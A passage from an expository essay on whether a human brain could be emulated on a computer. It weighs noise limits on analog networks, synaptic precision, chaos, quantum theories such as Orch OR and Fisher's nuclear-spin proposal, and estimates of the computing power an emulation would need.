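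Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the difficulty depends on what counts as an accurate description of the starting wave. If a Turing machine receives the wave's slopes as well as its heights, to any required accuracy, it can compute the later wave. It can also do so if accuracy is measured by the wave's energy, which depends on the slopes. The example therefore requires a physical wave with exactly the right infinitely fine ripples, and an observer who overlooks them at the start. It threatens brain emulation even less, because the standard equation for voltage spreading passively along a nerve fibre smooths ripples out.

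### What noise does to analog networks

Siegelmann's network needs every digit of its weights to have a reliable effect. But in a brain, ion channels open and close at random, and many impulses that reach a synapse release no transmitter.

In the late 1990s, Maass and Orponen studied how noise limits what analog networks can compute in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. In their model, a network follows its exact rule at each tick, and noise then shifts its state at random. The network recognises a set of input strings if it classifies every string correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. They proved that under any reasonable kind of noise, however weak, the network can recognise only sets that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory.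 The theorem covers networks of spiking neurons, and it holds even with unlimited time and arbitrary real weights.

Noise has this effect because it blurs neighbouring states together. Within a bounded range, only finitely many states remain far enough apart for the network to distinguish them reliably, and the later digits of a weight like w make no reliable difference. Such a network can still behave in very complex ways. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states. Maass and Orponen also showed that for any task a finite automaton can do, some analog network can do it with perfect reliability, provided the noise never moves its state too far.

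Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no such limit and occasionally produces a very large jump. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a network with this noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. For any such network, there is some number r such that its answer on long strings can depend only on the last r symbols. At every tick there is at least some small probability, c, that noise will put the network into a state unrelated to its previous one. The influence of the starting state is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − c at each tick, and eventually becomes too weak to support a reliable answer.

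The theorem is consistent with people remembering how a conversation began, because c may be tiny. If c were one in a trillion and a tick lasted a millisecond, the bound would take about 30 years to fall to a third of its starting value. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how long human memories last, but it is good evidence against infinite precision, because it applies to almost any analog system with this sort of noise. Siegelmann herself accepts that continuous noise can reduce the computational power of her networks to that of finite automata or less.

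### How precise synapses are

Biologists can estimate how many strengths a real synapse can reliably take. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) did this in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, using electron microscope images of a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses. In a few places the same axon (a neuron's output fibre) made two synapses on the same dendrite (a branch that receives input). Both synapses in such a pair had been exposed to the same history of signals. Since a synapse's size is closely correlated with its strength, any difference in size between the two indicates how imprecisely the brain sets that strength.

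The pairs were nearly identical. Across 17 pairs, seven of them from two other animals, the volume of the spine head (the small bulb on which the synapse sits) typically varied by about 8 per cent within a pair. Volumes across the whole sample ranged over a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range contains about 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.7 bits, if neighbouring sizes count as distinct when an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 per cent of the time. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) later gave a lower estimate of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several populations of mammalian spines.

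Seventeen pairs is a small sample, and a synapse may also store information in ways that its size does not reveal. Still, these figures fall far short of what Siegelmann's networks require. A decoder reading w from a synapse with 26 levels would reach noise by about the fifth digit. A brain could spread a longer table over many synapses, but the table would still be finite, so a computer could store it too.

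A precision of 8 per cent is surprising because synapses are so unreliable. Bartol and colleagues suggest that synapses achieve it by averaging over time. If an impulse has a one in ten chance of releasing transmitter, a synapse has to average over 1,306 impulses to reduce the resulting variation to 8 per cent. At one impulse a second, that takes about 22 minutes.

### Random events

If noise is part of how brains work, an emulation has to include it. Computers follow fixed rules, and an endless series of fair coin tosses will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can print. But an emulation only needs random events with the same probabilities as those in the original brain, not the particular events that would have happened there. It can get them from a physical noise source or, for practical purposes, from a standard pseudorandom number generator.

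Randomness also doesn't let a brain compute anything that a deterministic program can't. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that random bits add no computable functions if their probabilities are themselves computable. Suppose a machine tosses coins and gives the right answer more than half the time. An ordinary program can follow every possible sequence of tosses and add up the probability of each answer until one has more than half the total. This can be very slow, since even ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, but it always gives the right answer.

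Siegelmann found an exception for networks with rational weights that can toss a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number p. Such a network gains some power beyond Turing machines because counting heads gives it more and more digits of p. Davis's objection applies again, because those digits are useful only if they encode the answers to something. Counting is also slow, since estimating p to n binary digits takes roughly 4^n tosses, or about a trillion for twenty digits. And p must stay constant throughout, whereas the probability that a synapse releases transmitter changes from one burst of impulses to the next.

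### Chaos

Small errors can matter even when nothing uncomputable is involved. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting states grows exponentially until the two histories share only their general character. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) found evidence that the cortex amplifies small disturbances in this way. They recorded the voltage inside individual neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, the area that handles touch signals from the whiskers. From these recordings they estimated that one extra impulse in one neuron leads to about 28 extra impulses in the neurons it connects to.

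If each of those impulses caused another 28, there would be about 22,000 extra impulses after three rounds. Inhibition prevents such runaway growth, but the exact pattern of firing would soon be different. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the number of impulses over a period, rather than their exact timing, carries the information. A code based on exact timing would need large groups of inputs to arrive together and produce big, fast jumps in voltage, which the team very rarely saw.

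Chaos would amplify even tiny rounding errors in an emulation. Computers commonly store numbers to about 16 decimal digits, so suppose an emulation starts with a rounding error of one part in 10^16 and is otherwise perfect. Suppose also that errors grow e-fold (about 2.7 times) every 10 milliseconds, an illustrative rate. After t milliseconds the error is 10^-16 × e^(t/10). It becomes as large as the value itself when t = 10 × ln(10^16), which is about 368 milliseconds.

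No emulation can track one brain's exact future for long, even with more digits, because each extra decimal digit extends the prediction by only 23 milliseconds. Following the brain for an hour would take about 156,000 digits for every quantity in the model, and equally precise measurements of the original brain. Even if errors grew ten times more slowly, it would take more than 15,000 digits.

### Whether an emulation has to follow the same path

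The original brain could not repeat its own path either. If someone restored a brain to exactly the same state twice and gave it the same sights and sounds each time, different ion channels would happen to open and different synapses would happen to fail. Chaos would amplify these differences, and the two runs would soon diverge. An emulation would diverge from either run in the same way, so it makes little sense to require it to match the original more closely than the original would match itself.

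An emulation should instead behave in ways the original might have behaved, with about the same probabilities. This is the basis of Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that errors below the noise floor make no practical difference. Suppose a quantity in the brain varies from tick to tick with a standard deviation s, and the emulation always sets it too high by s/100. An ideal observer who saw one value and had to guess which system it came from would be right 50.2 per cent of the time.

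The same example shows that an error smaller than the noise can still matter, which weakens the argument. The emulation's error is always in the same direction, so it adds up while the noise averages out. An observer who saw 10,000 independent values would guess correctly 69 per cent of the time, and one who saw a million would almost never be wrong. If the errors were equally likely to go either way at each tick, they would only increase the total noise by about one part in 20,000. An emulation in which every synapse of one type was 1 per cent too strong might pass any test that lasted a second and still drift into moods or habits that the original person never had. People building emulations therefore have to worry more about small systematic errors than about rounding.

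Modellers may also mistake signal for noise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from one layer of the barrel cortex while mice actively felt objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the impulses came in periods a few milliseconds long after a touch. The number of impulses varied less than it would if they occurred independently at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible. The noise floor is evidently much lower in some cells and situations than in others, and an emulation that kept only average firing rates would lose this timing. But a digital computer can easily reproduce millisecond timing, which is far less precise than Siegelmann's argument requires.

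Sandberg and Bostrom noted that single cells can also matter. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* (2013) cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents detected the electrical stimulation of one neuron in the barrel cortex. However, the stimulus was a rapid train of impulses, much stronger than one stray impulse.

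An emulation could make different choices from the original and still be a faithful copy, because two runs of the original brain would also diverge. Over the years, a chance difference in firing could lead to a different remark, then a different friendship or career. The emulation would be living one of the lives that the person might have lived. A plan that depends on copying someone's values needs those values to survive in nearly all of these lives. Bartol and colleagues' work gives some reason for optimism, since it suggests that synapses settle at precise strengths by averaging over many unreliable events. Lasting traits could then remain stable even though the firing from moment to moment is chaotic. Researchers would still have to test whether a particular copy had kept the person's values, and such testing has its own difficulties.

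### Computing the odds

Weather forecasters work with chaos in this way. They may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but they can estimate well the range of temperatures for a date next year. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, use this comparison to separate chaos from a more serious problem, which is that some systems with simple, computable rules have long-run statistics that no program can calculate. Typically such a system can imitate any Turing machine, so its long-run behaviour depends on whether some program halts. If brains were like that, even the odds of what a person would eventually do might be uncomputable.

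Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved that noise removes this problem in a broad class of systems, even though it makes their next few moments harder to predict. They studied systems with a bounded range of states that move at each step according to a computable rule and then shift at random by up to a small distance ε. For almost every ε, a program can compute all of such a system's possible steady-state statistics to any accuracy. With Gaussian noise and a sufficiently well-behaved rule, the calculation is also efficient at scales finer than the noise, where the simple shape of the bell curve dominates.

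Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, explain this in terms of memory, which they define as the most information a system can carry from one moment to the next. A quantity that varies between 0 and 1, with noise of about one part in a thousand, can carry roughly 10 bits. They postulate that a physical system's memory limits what it can compute, even in unlimited time. They also extend the proof that noise makes long-run statistics computable, so that it covers some systems with infinitely many variables.

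These theorems concern closed systems that settle into a steady pattern, whereas a living brain takes in new information, learns and ages. They also don't make the calculation practical. A program that divided each variable's range into a thousand steps would face 1,000^d combinations for d variables, far too many to compute for a brain. But each run of an emulation only has to produce one random draw from the brain's possible behaviors, as each day of a person's life does, without calculating the odds of them all. To estimate how likely the emulated person was to make a particular choice, someone could restart the emulation from the same state 2,500 times with fresh noise and count the results. The typical sampling error would be one percentage point or less, but the count wouldn't show whether the model's rules matched those of the original brain.

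## Quantum processes inside neurons

Penrose looked for his uncomputable process in quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things. But people who call the brain "quantum" can mean several things, not all of which would threaten emulation.

People who say that neurons rely on quantum processes may mean only that quantum effects occur in them. This is true, since quantum mechanics governs every chemical bond, and cells in the retina can respond to a single photon. People building an emulation can usually account for these effects by measuring their results. To model an ion channel, they need to know how often it opens at each voltage, but not how the electrons inside it move.

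Other researchers claim that neurons perform quantum computation, meaning that they hold many particles in a joint quantum state and use it to process information. Such a brain would still be Turing-computable, but simulating it on ordinary hardware might take impossibly long. Penrose goes further and claims that brains use undiscovered physics that no computer can reproduce. Only uncomputable physics would put the brain beyond a Turing machine.

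### The cost of simulating a quantum system

Some atomic nuclei have a property called spin, with two basic states, "up" and "down". A nucleus can also be in a superposition, a combination of both states described by two numbers called amplitudes, a for up and b for down. Measuring the spin gives up with probability |a|² and down with probability |b|².

Two nuclei have four combinations of up and down, each with its own amplitude, and n nuclei have 2^n. If the nuclei are entangled, describing each one separately would miss correlations between them, so a simulator may need to store every amplitude. Fifty nuclei have about 10^15 amplitudes, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Three hundred nuclei have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than any computer could list.

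A Turing machine can calculate how quantum amplitudes change, to any required accuracy, because quantum mechanics gives a computable rule for the change. It can then pick a measurement result at random with the right probabilities. Quantum computers therefore cannot solve the halting problem either. Their advantage is speed, and if a brain performed quantum computation, someone could try to emulate it on a quantum computer.

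Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, describes Penrose and others as arguing that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain. This understates Penrose's position, which is that some brain processes are uncomputable, so even a quantum computer couldn't reproduce them.

The exponential growth in computing resources is also a worst case. If 300 nuclei are entangled only in pairs, a simulator needs four amplitudes for each of the 150 pairs, or 600 in total. And if the surroundings destroy superpositions almost at once, a classical description with some random noise is usually enough. The computing resources needed to simulate a brain therefore depend on how many of its particles are entangled with each other, and for how long.

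### Orchestrated objective reduction

In the 1990s Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that uncomputable physics occurs in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. A microtubule is about 25 nanometres wide, and its wall consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, describes much of the proposed mechanism.

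1. A tubulin molecule can take different shapes, and it enters a superposition of two of them. The positions of each atomic nucleus in the two shapes differ by about the width of the nucleus, a few millionths of a nanometre.
2. Many tubulins become entangled and work together as a quantum computer. Meanwhile a gel of another protein, actin, surrounds the microtubules and isolates them.
3. Mass curves spacetime, so two arrangements of mass in superposition also put two slightly different spacetimes in superposition. Penrose argues that this is unstable and that the system collapses into one arrangement after a time t = ħ/E.
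4. Neither chance nor an algorithm selects the arrangement. Penrose attributes the choice to an uncomputable influence built into the fine structure of spacetime.
5. The selected shapes of the tubulins affect how the neuron fires, and the collapse is also a moment of conscious experience. The gel then liquefies, and the microtubules can exchange signals with the rest of the cell.

In the formula, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. A greater difference means a larger E and a faster collapse.

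According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, Hameroff and Penrose originally set t at 25 milliseconds. This is one cycle of a 40-hertz brain rhythm that they associated with consciousness. The formula then gives

E = ħ/t = (1.05 × 10^-34) / 0.025 ≈ 4 × 10^-33 joules.

The typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature is about 4 × 10^-21 joules, a trillion times E. This doesn't refute the theory, because E measures the difference between two arrangements, not a force that must overcome thermal motion. But the superposition would have to be extremely well isolated from the jostling of nearby molecules.

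Reaching this E takes about 2 × 10^10 tubulins, which Ma and Wang equate to the number in a few thousand neurons. The collapse time is inversely proportional to the number of tubulins, so collapse with a billion tubulins would take 500 milliseconds, the figure that Hagan and colleagues give.

In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose began to use a much shorter time, 10^-7 seconds. A superposition that brief is easier to sustain, but it must involve about 10^15 tubulins, one in ten thousand of those in the brain. It would also last only about a millionth as long as a typical mental event. They suggested that microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies could account for this difference by producing slow beats, as two musical notes of nearly the same pitch do. Vibrations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 hertz, for example, would produce a beat of 40 hertz.

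### How long superpositions last in a warm brain

A superposition is useful for computing only while it stays isolated. If a molecule bounces off a particle that is in two places at once, the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the particle was, so it carries away information about the position. Through this process, called decoherence, the two alternatives lose the ability to interfere with each other, and the particle behaves as if it were in one place or the other.

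Tegmark calculated how quickly a quantum superposition would break down in a neuron. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have about a million ions both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. Collisions with other ions or water molecules would destroy this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. Even if firing moved a single ion, the superposition would last only about 10^-14 seconds.

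Tegmark considered a kink in a microtubule, a place where the electrical polarisation of the tubulins reverses, and supposed that the kink was in two positions at once. The electric field of the nearest ion alone would destroy that superposition in about 10^-13 seconds.

Hagan and colleagues, including Hameroff, replied in 2002. They agreed that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and resting, but said that Orch OR doesn't require it. They objected that Tegmark had analysed a model of microtubules that nobody had proposed. He had assumed that the superposed positions were at least 24 nanometres apart, roughly ten million times the separation in Orch OR. He had also treated the kink as a net electric charge, although tubulin's positive and negative charges largely offset each other. After changing these assumptions and allowing for how water weakens electric forces, they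 calculated a decoherence time of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds.

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a firing and a resting neuron (Tegmark) | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Superposition of a kink in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10^-13 |
| Superposition of tubulin shapes (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| The same, if actin gel shields the microtubules (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
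| A neuron firing | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| Collapse in the original version of Orch OR | 2.5 × 10^-2 |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10^-2 to 1 |

The criticism of Tegmark's separation is fair if the target is Orch OR, but the corrected times are still too short, by a factor of 250 to 2,500, for a collapse after 25 milliseconds. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues suppose that actin gel and ordered layers of water keep disturbances hundreds of nanometres away from a bundle of microtubules. They also suggest that the cell's energy supply could sustain the quantum state, as a power supply sustains the coherent light of a laser. Actin gels do form in neurons, but the paper reports no measurement of a superposition surviving inside one.

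Another weakness of their estimate is that it uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin molecule, whereas Orch OR requires a billion or more in superposition together. Each additional tubulin is another place where the surroundings can destroy the joint state. If each had its own nearby ion, Tegmark's method implies that the survival time would be divided by the square root of the number of tubulins. A billion tubulins would make it about 30,000 times shorter, or at most a few billionths of a second without shielding.

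Hagan and colleagues also point out that Tegmark's formula gives faster decoherence at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a later paper on the dispute, argues that this objection is mistaken about the temperature range. In any case, an approximation that fails near absolute zero can still be adequate at 37 degrees Celsius.

Tegmark also argues more generally that even if some unknown part of the brain stayed coherent, it would lose that coherence when it communicated with neurons, which decohere constantly. This is a problem for theories in which a lasting quantum state spans the firing of many neurons. The argument doesn't rule out quantum computation, because an engineered quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads the answer. But the computation would have to finish before the neuron received the result.

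### Microtubules and anaesthetics

If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disturbing those states, and a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay unconsciousness. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the second prediction on eight male rats. The researchers repeatedly exposed each rat to the anaesthetic gas isoflurane and measured the time until it could no longer turn itself over, the standard sign of unconsciousness in rodents. After several sessions they injected epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, and continued the sessions for up to 22 days.

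The rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness after the injection, and seven of the eight had longer average times. The researchers who timed them didn't know when the drug had been given. However, every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats may have taken longer because they had become used to isoflurane. In a separate group of four rats that never received the drug, times also rose by 69 seconds over about 70 days.

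Khan and colleagues estimated that growing tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the increase in the treated rats. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase was 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain all of it. A control group that received dummy injections on the same schedule would have largely settled whether it did.

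Li, You and colleagues (2025) used such controls in a mouse study, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, and their results conflict with the simple prediction. They gave 12 male mice the related drug epothilone D every day for two weeks and gave 12 others salt water. The treated mice were *more* sensitive to the anaesthetic. Half of them lost the ability to right themselves at an isoflurane concentration of 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for the controls. Paclitaxel, which also stabilises microtubules, had a small effect in the opposite direction. The corresponding concentrations were 1.05 per cent for 11 treated mice and 0.98 per cent for 12 controls.

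Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, writes in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. The study does support some interaction, but not the prediction that stabilising microtubules makes animals harder to anaesthetise, since one stabilising drug clearly made the mice easier to anaesthetise.

Neither experiment measured a quantum effect. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, so a drug that alters microtubules could affect synapses through ordinary chemistry. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be consistent with classical theories, though they consider Orch OR the better explanation. At most, these results could show that an emulation needs to include some effects of microtubules on neurons. They are not evidence of quantum computation, let alone uncomputable physics.

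### Light and energy in microtubules

Optical experiments offer more direct evidence of quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophans in a microtubule structure could exhibit superradiance, in which molecules share one excitation and emit light faster than any of them would alone.

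The team also measured how much of the absorbed light different samples re-emitted in water at room temperature. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* reports 12.4 per cent for free tryptophan, 6.8 per cent for separate tubulin molecules, and 17.6 per cent for assembled microtubules. The increase when tubulin assembles into microtubules fits the prediction of collective behaviour. The evidence for larger structures, such as the bundles of microtubules in axons, comes from modelling.

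In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues studied how far absorbed energy travels between tryptophans in microtubules. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres, and the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. Ma and Wang think 6.6 nanometres is hard to explain unless the energy moves as a quantum wave for part of the way. That distance is still shorter than one tubulin molecule, which is 8 nanometres long.

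These experiments support the claim that quantum effects occur in microtubules, at least in purified samples under ultraviolet light. A quantum computer also needs controllable states and operations that combine them, and neither experiment demonstrated those. A single excitation shared among many tryptophans isn't necessarily hard to simulate either. If it can be on any of 100,000 tryptophans, a simulator needs only 100,000 amplitudes, rather than 2^100,000.

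Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has made stronger claims about living cells, reporting that microtubules vibrate at frequencies from kilohertz to terahertz and that altering these vibrations changes the firing of cultured neurons. Ma and Wang take this as support for the vibrations having some function in neurons, but note that other researchers still need to establish whether the effects are reproducible and meet the conditions of Orch OR. If the vibrations are classical, an emulation could include them as one more variable in each neuron.

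### Nuclear spins

Nuclear spins avoid much of the decoherence problem because they interact only weakly with their surroundings. In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that brains might use the spins of phosphorus nuclei for quantum computation. In the mechanism as Ma and Wang describe it, chemical reactions produce phosphate ions with entangled spins, and these join calcium ions in clusters called Posner molecules, each with six phosphorus nuclei. Two entangled clusters may then drift into different neurons. When clusters bind and break up, they release calcium, which triggers the release of neurotransmitter. Entanglement would make these events coincide in the two neurons.

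Fisher's proposal requires no uncomputable physics, but emulation could need a great deal of computing power if entanglement spread widely among Posner molecules. Fifty of these molecules contain 300 phosphorus nuclei, whose joint state could take 2^300 amplitudes to describe. If the molecules were entangled only in pairs, each pair would have 12 nuclei and need 4,096 amplitudes, which a computer can easily handle.

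Fisher predicted that the nuclear spins in Posner molecules could stay coherent for seconds, minutes or longer. Later calculations that included the magnetic forces between nuclei in the same molecule gave much shorter times, and other work suggests that the molecules may be less symmetrical than his proposal needs. Ma and Wang report that nobody has directly observed entanglement between these spins, inside or outside a living body.

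Experimenters can test for an effect of nuclear spin by comparing isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Isotopes have nearly identical chemistry but can differ in spin. In 2020 Chen and colleagues lowered the calcium in the brain fluid of anaesthetised mice, which deepened the anaesthesia. They then injected either calcium-40, which has no nuclear spin, or calcium-43, which has one. Both reversed the deepening, with no significant difference between them. Ma and Wang treat this as evidence against Fisher's proposal, though the test was indirect because the proposal depends mainly on phosphorus spins.

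More surprisingly, the potency of xenon, an anaesthetic gas that hardly reacts with anything, may depend on its nuclear spin. In 2018 Li, Lu and colleagues compared four xenon isotopes in mice, two with nuclear spin and two without. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues used their data in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (2021) to calculate that xenon-131 and xenon-129, which have spin, were only 71 and 67 per cent as potent as spinless xenon-132. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Neven, Zalcman and colleagues think the isotopes' small differences in mass are unlikely to explain this, but that the effect still needs confirmation.

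Even if the effect is real, it does not have to involve quantum computation. Smith and colleagues explain it by radical pairs, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of nearby nuclei influence the spins of these electrons, which affect how often the pair reacts in each possible way. An emulator could represent this as a change in reaction rates, as it would for other chemistry. Lithium isotopes also reportedly differ in how they affect animal behaviour, but lithium acts on the brain in many ways, and no experiment has linked the difference to Posner molecules.

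Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez made a more ambitious claim in 2022. Using MRI scans intended to suppress ordinary signals, they detected small signals in awake people that followed the heartbeat, and interpreted them as a sign of entanglement in the brain. A critic replied that pulsing blood and known magnetic effects could produce similar signals. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication in a peer-reviewed journal.

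### Tests of gravitational collapse

Orch OR also depends on a claim about physics outside the brain, that gravity makes superpositions collapse. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same collapse time as Penrose by a different route. In the notation of Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, the energy in the formula t = ħ/E is

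E = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

Here G is the gravitational constant and δρ(r) is the difference in density between the two arrangements at the point r. The double integral adds up the contributions of every pair of points r and r′. If particles were points, E would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly, so each particle's mass has to be spread over a small distance R₀. Diósi left R₀ for experiments to determine. In Penrose's approach, it depends on the spread of the particle's own quantum state.

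Diósi also supplied equations for how the collapse unfolds. They imply that collapses constantly give particles tiny random kicks, which make charged particles emit radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain that blocks almost all cosmic rays. Over about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, and they had expected 506 from known sources.

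The predicted number of additional events is about 1.8 × 10^-29 divided by R₀³, with R₀ in metres. Penrose's approach gives R₀ of about 5 × 10^-12 metres for nuclei in the germanium crystal, which implies roughly 140,000 additional events. Donadi and colleagues observed only 70 more than expected, and concluded that R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10^-11 metres, about eleven times Penrose's value. In 2026, data from the XENONnT dark-matter detector raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10^-10 metres.

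Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the Gran Sasso team, caution that these experiments rule out only Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's value of R₀. Diósi's equations are still viable with a larger R₀, and a version in which the random kicks have fewer high frequencies might predict less of the radiation that the detectors can measure. Penrose never gave equations for the collapse, so his formula alone predicts no radiation and remains untested.

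A direct test would put a fairly heavy object in a superposition and observe whether it collapses when Penrose's theory predicts. Penrose and his collaborators proposed using a mirror of about 10^-12 kilograms, for which Donadi and colleagues calculate a collapse time of 2 to 13 milliseconds. Experimenters still cannot isolate such a mirror well enough from heat and other disturbances. The 2 × 10^10 tubulins in the original Orch OR have a mass of about 4 × 10^-12 kilograms, so the brain would have to keep a comparable mass isolated in superposition at body temperature, many times a second.

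### The uncomputable choice

Even if an experiment confirmed gravitational collapse, it would not show that brains are uncomputable. In Diósi's version, the outcome of each collapse is random, so an emulation could treat it like any other noise in the brain. Orch OR implies that brains can do more than a Turing machine only because Penrose also proposes that something uncomputable selects the outcome. None of the experiments on anaesthetics, tryptophan, isotopes or gravitational collapse tested this proposal.

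Penrose has given no equation for these choices, so nobody can calculate what an emulation without them would get wrong. If they were indistinguishable from chance, an emulation could use random numbers instead. To matter for behaviour, they would have to differ from chance in a way that helped people think. In Penrose's account they make mathematical understanding possible, so an emulation that used random numbers should be noticeably worse at mathematics than the person it copied.

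## How much computing a brain would need

If neurons use only ordinary chemistry and electricity, a computer can in principle reproduce what they do, but the calculation could still be too large to be practical. Researchers measure the demand in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human brain from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The range is wide because nobody knows what level of detail an emulation needs.

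| What the model tracks | FLOP/s in the 2008 roadmap |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their impulses | 10^18 |
| Voltages and ion channels in separate stretches of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 |
| Where protein complexes are inside each cell | 10^30 |

The supercomputer El Capitan has a measured speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, fast enough for the second row. The third row would take about 6,000 such machines, and the last row more than 500 billion. Peak speeds have recently tripled about every two years. If that continued, one machine would be fast enough for the third row in about 16 years and for the last in about 50.

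Simulating individual atoms is even less feasible. These simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of an ion channel's activity, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, whereas channels often take milliseconds to open or close. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic simulations to help emulators indirectly, by supplying numbers for simpler models.

### Counting the operations

Most brain simulations advance in small steps of time, typically 0.1 milliseconds. At each step the program updates every neuron and every synapse, so the demand is

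FLOP/s = (N × a + S × b) / Δt

where N is the number of neurons, S the number of synapses, a and b the operations needed to update one of each, and Δt the length of a step in seconds.

The amount of computing a brain simulation needs depends on the choice of neuron model. A simple point neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of activity. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels that produce an impulse, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations, because each compartment has its own voltage and channels.

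Zanichelli and colleagues consider a moderately detailed scenario in which each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. Updating such a neuron takes about 345 operations, and updating such a synapse about 8. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, so

FLOP/s = (8.6 × 10^10 × 345 + 1.7 × 10^14 × 8) / 10^-4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19.

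Synapses account for 98 per cent of this total. Updating each one takes little computation, but there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron.

### An estimate from the mouse

A quicker method is to multiply a cost per neuron by the number of neurons. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, where the lower figures are for point neurons and the higher ones for neurons with five compartments. At the same cost per neuron, a human brain would need

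- 86 billion × 0.3 to 4 million ≈ 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- 86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

El Capitan is five times as fast as the higher speed estimate requires and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so on paper a sufficient machine already exists. But that speed estimate is about 40 times lower than the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s calculated above. It allows four million FLOP/s per neuron, or 400 operations per step, which is less than one for each of a neuron's 2,000 synapses, so it can't include updating every synapse at every step. The memory estimate evidently includes synapses, since it allows 8 to 15 bytes for each.

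Both estimates also leave out glial cells and neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. They omit the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories, so they describe an emulation that can react but cannot learn. They also exclude the computing needed to fit the model to experimental data before anyone runs it. Zanichelli and colleagues could find no reliable general estimate of how much computing that fitting would take.

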